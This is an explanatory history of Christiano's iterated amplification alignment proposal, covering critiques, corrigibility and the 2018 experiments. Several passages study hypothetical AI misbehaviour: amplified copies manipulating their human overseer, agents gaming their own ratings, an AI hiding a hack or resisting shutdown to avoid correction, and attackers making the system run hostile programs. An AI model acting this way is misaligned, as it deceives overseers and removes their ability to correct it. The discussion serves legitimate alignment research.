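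Eric Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for an objection to meta-execution. The method is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. Agents could store a program in their messages and work through it step by step. An attacker might therefore send an input that the system runs as a program, even though no agent sees anything harmful. Langlois pointed out that systems become Turing complete easily, often by accident, and that attackers can take over ordinary software by stringing together fragments of its own code.

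A system that can run any program need not run whatever an attacker sends, just as a person can read instructions without following them. But the agents would have to notice the attack, and William Saunders added that this may be harder when each agent sees little of the input. The security each agent gains from seeing less may therefore not carry over to the whole system. Langlois's argument isn't a proof, and *Prize for probable problems* calls it an intuition pump. In a later note on his original proposal, Christiano still found the basic approach plausible but accepted that meta-execution can't work on its own.

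### Aligned parts and the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected more broadly in March 2018 that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared amplification to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese, and that the person inside would then have no say in what it did. They couldn't even make a restaurant order reflect their own taste, because they wouldn't know which symbols were about food.

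Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic at the start of a day, understand algebra by the end and then stop. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the technique, unless they were carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then not affect what the program did. This is the same problem as in the relativity textbook example, except that it now concerns safety as well as ability.

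Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could end up carrying out an unaligned search, and that he would then face the original problem again. He thought the real disagreement was over how far intellectual work can be broken into small pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He also accepted that amplification can do no better than a human who can think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

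Yudkowsky's objection refutes the Bootstrapping Lemma as a general rule about aligned parts. Christiano's narrower claim is easier to defend, but it depends on having a way to tell whether a combination of agents has begun to optimise for something harmful, and he didn't have one. This problem is more pressing for universal amplification, because its agents can run any program, and running one that nobody understands may be the only way to do a task that is hard to divide.

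Developers could also amplify in small steps and check the system after each one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a survey of ways to justify the safety of advanced AI, describes speeding up a safe system first twofold, then fivefold, and so on up to a hundredfold. At every step, developers would have to show again that the system was not pretending to be aligned. The survey describes modest amplification as intuitively safe, but says it will probably preserve safety only up to a point. Small steps make that point easier to find, provided the checks still work on the stronger system.

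In 2016 Christiano judged capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and unlikely to be a good direction for machine learning researchers interested in alignment. He recommended it to people with a philosophical focus who wanted to work on something neglected. He found its difficulty hard to guess, because existing ideas might already be good enough, or the problem might be a restatement of the whole alignment problem. He thought that if amplification contained the hardest part of alignment, then alignment would have little to do with the algorithmic challenge of building an intelligence. But two years later, Christiano and colleagues were using machine learning to test amplification on algorithmic tasks.

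## How the proposal changed between 2016 and 2018

### A human in every round

In ALBA, the human rates only the first agent. Each later overseer consists of copies of the previous agent, which may consult the human but don't have to. Capability amplification, in October 2016, put a person in charge of the copies. In a post of 19 March 2017 Christiano wrote the amplified system as Hᴬ, meaning a human expert H who has, say, an hour to think and can consult the agent A thousands of times. With a human in every round, the whole scheme fits in the one line that *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) uses to summarise it, where A[n] is the agent after n rounds:

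A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Christiano and colleagues explained in 2018 that the process still needs a human because nobody has an external measure of a good answer to a hard question. The human sets the standard implicitly when splitting the question and combining the partial answers, which usually involves value judgments. Christiano did not consider this need permanent, and later wrote that the process might start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead of a person.

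Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human's judgment decides anything. In a late round, H can't follow the work unaided and relies on copies of A[n] to summarise information and predict results. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that the copies could then steer H towards any decision, even without lying. This could happen without the copies conspiring. Suppose H runs several copies and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours the methods that produce such plans fastest, which after a few rounds may include manipulating H.

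The March 2017 post also proposed replacing ALBA's chain of separate agents with a single agent that trains continuously while helping H to rate it. Christiano thought this more practical but riskier. The agent might manipulate its ratings so that they reward further manipulation, which would sustain the pattern. To prevent this, H could sometimes work without the agent or consult an older version of it. A single agent would also be harder to throttle, because developers could no longer set the capability of each level separately.

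Christiano said he would be happy with a total overhead of about 20%, half from slower training and half from the overseer's ratings. He gave a probability of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents of this kind.

### From ratings to imitation

The agents in *ALBA* learn only from ratings, but the code that Christiano published for it on GitHub combines imitation with reinforcement learning. He wrote the code to state the scheme precisely, not to train anything. Its functions turn one agent into another. For example, one function amplifies an agent, and another returns a new agent that imitates the one it was given. The code uses placeholders for the powerful learning algorithms, so the main function does nothing useful until somebody supplies a real algorithm that combines imitation and reinforcement learning.

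One version of the code does run, using memory in place of learning. It records what the overseer does in each situation and prompts the overseer whenever a new one comes up. The user plays the overseer, typing commands to open a message, ask a new agent a question or send a reply. Christiano warned that it was hard to get this version to do anything. He also said the code had "a number of deal-breaking problems" and that a powerful AI trained with it definitely wouldn't be aligned. He expected that either these problems would be addressed or ALBA would turn out to be unworkable.

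Imitation makes the safety argument easier to state. In one reader's example, A[0] does nothing, and each round trains the next agent to imitate one human working with two copies of the current agent. A[1] then imitates one person, A[2] a group of three, A[3] a group of seven, and A[*n*] a group of 2ⁿ − 1. The reader thought IDA was safe in this form but unsafe if each agent maximises a reward from the amplified system. Hubinger later treated imitative and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. His imitative version does not rely on imitation alone, because the amplified system also inspects the model at intervals during training.

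Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting part of the scheme. He wrote in March 2018 that developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be no more inclined than that person to add the hidden function. But he thought it was harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An AI able to copy people exactly would therefore already be dangerously powerful, and he doubted that a looser copy would be as trustworthy as the original person.

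Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer who understood the agent's thinking to detect hidden side effects, and other techniques to find situations where the agent might behave badly. Imitation therefore still required informed oversight, which was already the main gap in ALBA's safety argument.

### From "aligned" to "corrigible"

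Christiano had told Armstrong that "benign" might be a better concept than "aligned at capacity *c*", and the March 2017 post adopted the new term. A benign agent may be incompetent, but it has no aims that conflict with its user's. The new standard does not refer to capacity. The post also requires training to be robust, so that an agent stays benign in situations unlike those it trained on. This assumption was implicit in ALBA's Oversight Lemma. Christiano now called robustness the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme.

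Another standard emerged in 2017, in a discussion of a critique by Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked how anyone could be confident that an AI's deliberation would reach the conclusions people would reach on careful reflection. Christiano replied that it didn't have to, as long as the AI was competent and helped people stay in control of it while they reflected however they preferred. Wei Dai objected that failing to work out what people would value on reflection looked like a kind of incompetence, and that an AI with this failing might be incompetent in other ways too.

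Christiano asked whether the same doubt would stop him from using a toaster. He argued that if he watched a less capable engineer build one and saw nothing tricky, he could trust it without a theory of how engineers think. Wei Dai answered that people have strong evidence from experience that toasters don't distort their thinking, but no comparable evidence about amplified systems. An AI's subtle errors would also matter more if other superintelligent systems were looking for errors to exploit.

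Christiano used the term "corrigibility" for this disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. As Wei Dai explained it, corrigibility is attractive because it tolerates error. An AI with slightly wrong values has a motive to manipulate people into accepting them or to stop people from switching it off, but an AI with a slightly wrong idea of how to be helpful seems less likely to do either. Wei Dai warned that this advantage might not be real.

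On 1 April 2018 he published the objection that won one of Christiano's prizes, arguing that agents may be unable to learn corrigibility safely. He compared the problem to translation. A good translator's knowledge applies to whole sentences, and much of it is inaccessible to introspection, so a translator who sees only fragments cannot use it. Being helpful likewise requires a model of the user, a sense of what a request means in context, and judgment about what keeps the user in control. Security amplification breaks requests into small pieces, so it may leave an overseer that takes everything literally.

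The system could instead learn about people from outside sources, including by asking them. But it would face the same choice, because long and complex exchanges might corrupt the people it learns from, while short ones would leave out much of what it needs to know.

Christiano's answer depended on separating incompetence from incorrigibility. Wei Dai imagined an AI that, when asked to make money, hacks undetectably into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano didn't consider this incorrigible, but he would if the AI hid the hack because it knew its user would otherwise correct it. He thought a competent agent would probably avoid the original mistake, and that the user could recover if it didn't.

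Christiano also thought the overseer's choice of question mattered. Asking "What behavior is best according to values V?" leads to a plan that takes V as correct, with no reason to check it or leave room for correction. He preferred to ask what the agent should do *given that* V is its best guess about the user's values, which makes learning more about the user worthwhile. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

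His distinction answers the bank example but only part of the objection. An agent that deliberately evades correction has to know that it is doing so, and working on small pieces of a task may give it little opportunity to do this. But an agent also has to recognise which actions would take control away from the user, and an overly literal agent may not.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October that DeepMind had built a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called the program "a nice proof-of-concept" of his strategy.

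AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that quickly estimates which moves are promising and who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of a search that uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The search is slower than the network alone but finds better moves. The network then learns to predict which move the search will choose, which makes the next search stronger. In Christiano's terms, the search is amplification and the training is distillation.

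Christiano also saw in AlphaGo Zero the idea behind capability amplification, which is to define an improvement to a policy instead of defining a goal. He thought that using the program's search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a policy "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned if it started out close enough to aligned.

Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero's training doesn't drift because the rules of Go determine who wins. He described a Go-playing network that processes a position in repeated steps and plays somewhat better when it runs for longer. In his example, developers train a second network to directly produce the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for another 200 steps, and repeat. If extra steps stop helping at some point, the procedure can't improve play beyond that point, and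 developers couldn't tell from the training whether play was getting better or worse.

Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. AlexMennen (2018) raised a different difficulty in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People usually measure success at Go on a single scale that doesn't separate alignment from capability, so AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that alternating amplification and distillation can increase ability, but it doesn't test whether they preserve an agent's intentions.

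### The name and Cotra's account

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the name IDA in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post on Christiano's blog. The post was out by 5 March 2018, when habryka (2018) recommended it on the forum LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. Christiano preferred a shorter name. That October he collected his posts in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), which presented the March 2017 version as the general outline. ALBA had become one way of carrying out that outline.

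Cotra presented IDA as a response to a trade-off. Rewarding an agent for the eventual consequences of its actions lets it discover strategies no person would think of, but it ends up optimising a proxy for what developers want. Narrow methods, such as imitation or ratings of individual choices, are safer but keep the agent close to human ability. IDA uses narrow methods for distillation and relies on amplification for the extra ability. In Cotra's example, H trains a personal assistant, then assigns one copy to schedule meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance a budget.

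Cotra listed conditions that seemed necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two restate ALBA's lemmas by requiring that distillation and amplification each preserve alignment. The third is that some human experts are above a threshold of generality, meaning they could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve if they had unlimited time and memory and equally intelligent assistants. The non-profit Ought was gathering evidence on this third condition and on whether amplification preserves alignment.

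Her account differs from Christiano's in two ways. It assumes that the first assistant has nearly human ability, an assumption Christiano said he would probably correct. It also omits corrigibility, which Wei Dai regarded as central to how the scheme was supposed to work.

### The 2018 experiments

In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn this way without receiving correct answers to the full problems. Their agent, X, was a neural network that answered questions about a set of facts, such as the edges of a graph. An algorithm written for each task replaced the human. It split a question into subquestions, passed them to X and combined the answers.

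The training ran four processes at once:

1. The stand-in, H, answered sample questions with X's help, and the system recorded each of its decisions.
2. A second network, H′, learned to predict those decisions.
3. H′ took over H's role and worked with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers directly.

At first X answered at random, so H could solve only questions that needed no help from X. X learned to answer those, which let H solve slightly harder ones. In the permutation task, the system might have to find where an item ends up after 13 rounds of the same shuffle. H asks X where the item is after six rounds, asks where an item starting from that position would be after six more, and then looks up the effect of one round. These lookups were always correct.

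| Task | What X had to find | How H split the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after up to 63 rounds of a shuffle | Two half-length questions, plus one round if the number is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of others | Find the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the tree that contains a given point | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |
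| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, ask for the rest and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The researchers also trained the same kind of network on correct answers, using ordinary supervised learning. Amplification learned every task with at worst a modest slowdown compared with this baseline, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table, because splitting a problem is much easier to learn than solving it. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more calls.

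The results partly answer the worry about grounding, since training was stable even though X was learning from a system that contained X. To help keep it stable, the researchers generated answers with an average of recent versions of X, much like Christiano's 2017 suggestion to consult older versions. The truthful lookups also helped, but many real questions have no equivalent. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on hard questions than X was on the easier ones they depended on, because it needed several correct answers at once. This was a mild form of the multiplying errors that had worried Christiano in 2016.

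The experiments left most of the 2016 claims untested. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence that people can divide interesting real tasks. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that using a real human would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later. X learned by copying answers, so the experiments did not test whether an agent can learn from rare ratings. They also did not test whether amplification preserves good intentions, because the tasks had only right and wrong answers.

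X could also solve a problem in a completely different way from H. This made the finished agent efficient, but it also meant that the agent might not reason sensibly even if the task was divided sensibly. ALBA's overseer was supposed to judge individual steps partly to avoid procedures that nobody understood.

One reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that safe distillation was the hardest part of the scheme, and noted that the 2018 paper had not focused on it. The reader imagined OpenAI building a general AI as fast as possible, and then an aligned one with a strict version of IDA. They gave a 5% chance that the aligned project would take at most twice as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. These guesses are far more pessimistic than the 20% overhead Christiano had in mind.

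### Later judgments

Christiano came to describe iterated amplification as a general framework with two parts still to be specified, and he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan uses a similar name, "amplified oversight", for the company's work on AI-assisted oversight.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies AI modelled on the brain, rejected IDA in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026). He thinks IDA's algorithms would never produce systems powerful enough to matter much, either to the danger from superintelligence or to its solution, and compares their likely importance to that of search engines. He thinks this partly because an agent can't learn by imitation to keep learning the way a person does.

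Byrnes still wants to save the idea of approval-directed agents. Such an agent judges a plan by what its overseer would think of it *now*, so a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly even if the overseer would approve of it afterward. Byrnes sees something similar in a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values it, so he wouldn't trick that person into thinking him honest. But the AI would need a learned model of its overseer, which might be wrong, and no overseer can judge a plan involving science they have never heard of. IDA was an attempt to solve both problems, and Byrnes has no replacement for it yet.

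One reader doubted that IDA-like agents had such a low ceiling, given that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The reader suggested that the argument against IDA was too strong if it implied this couldn't happen, and that perhaps it showed only that such agents wouldn't stay *aligned* on the way to superintelligence. The result is good evidence against low ceilings for AI in general, but weaker evidence about IDA, because developers can check many mathematical answers automatically and Christiano designed his scheme for tasks where they can't.
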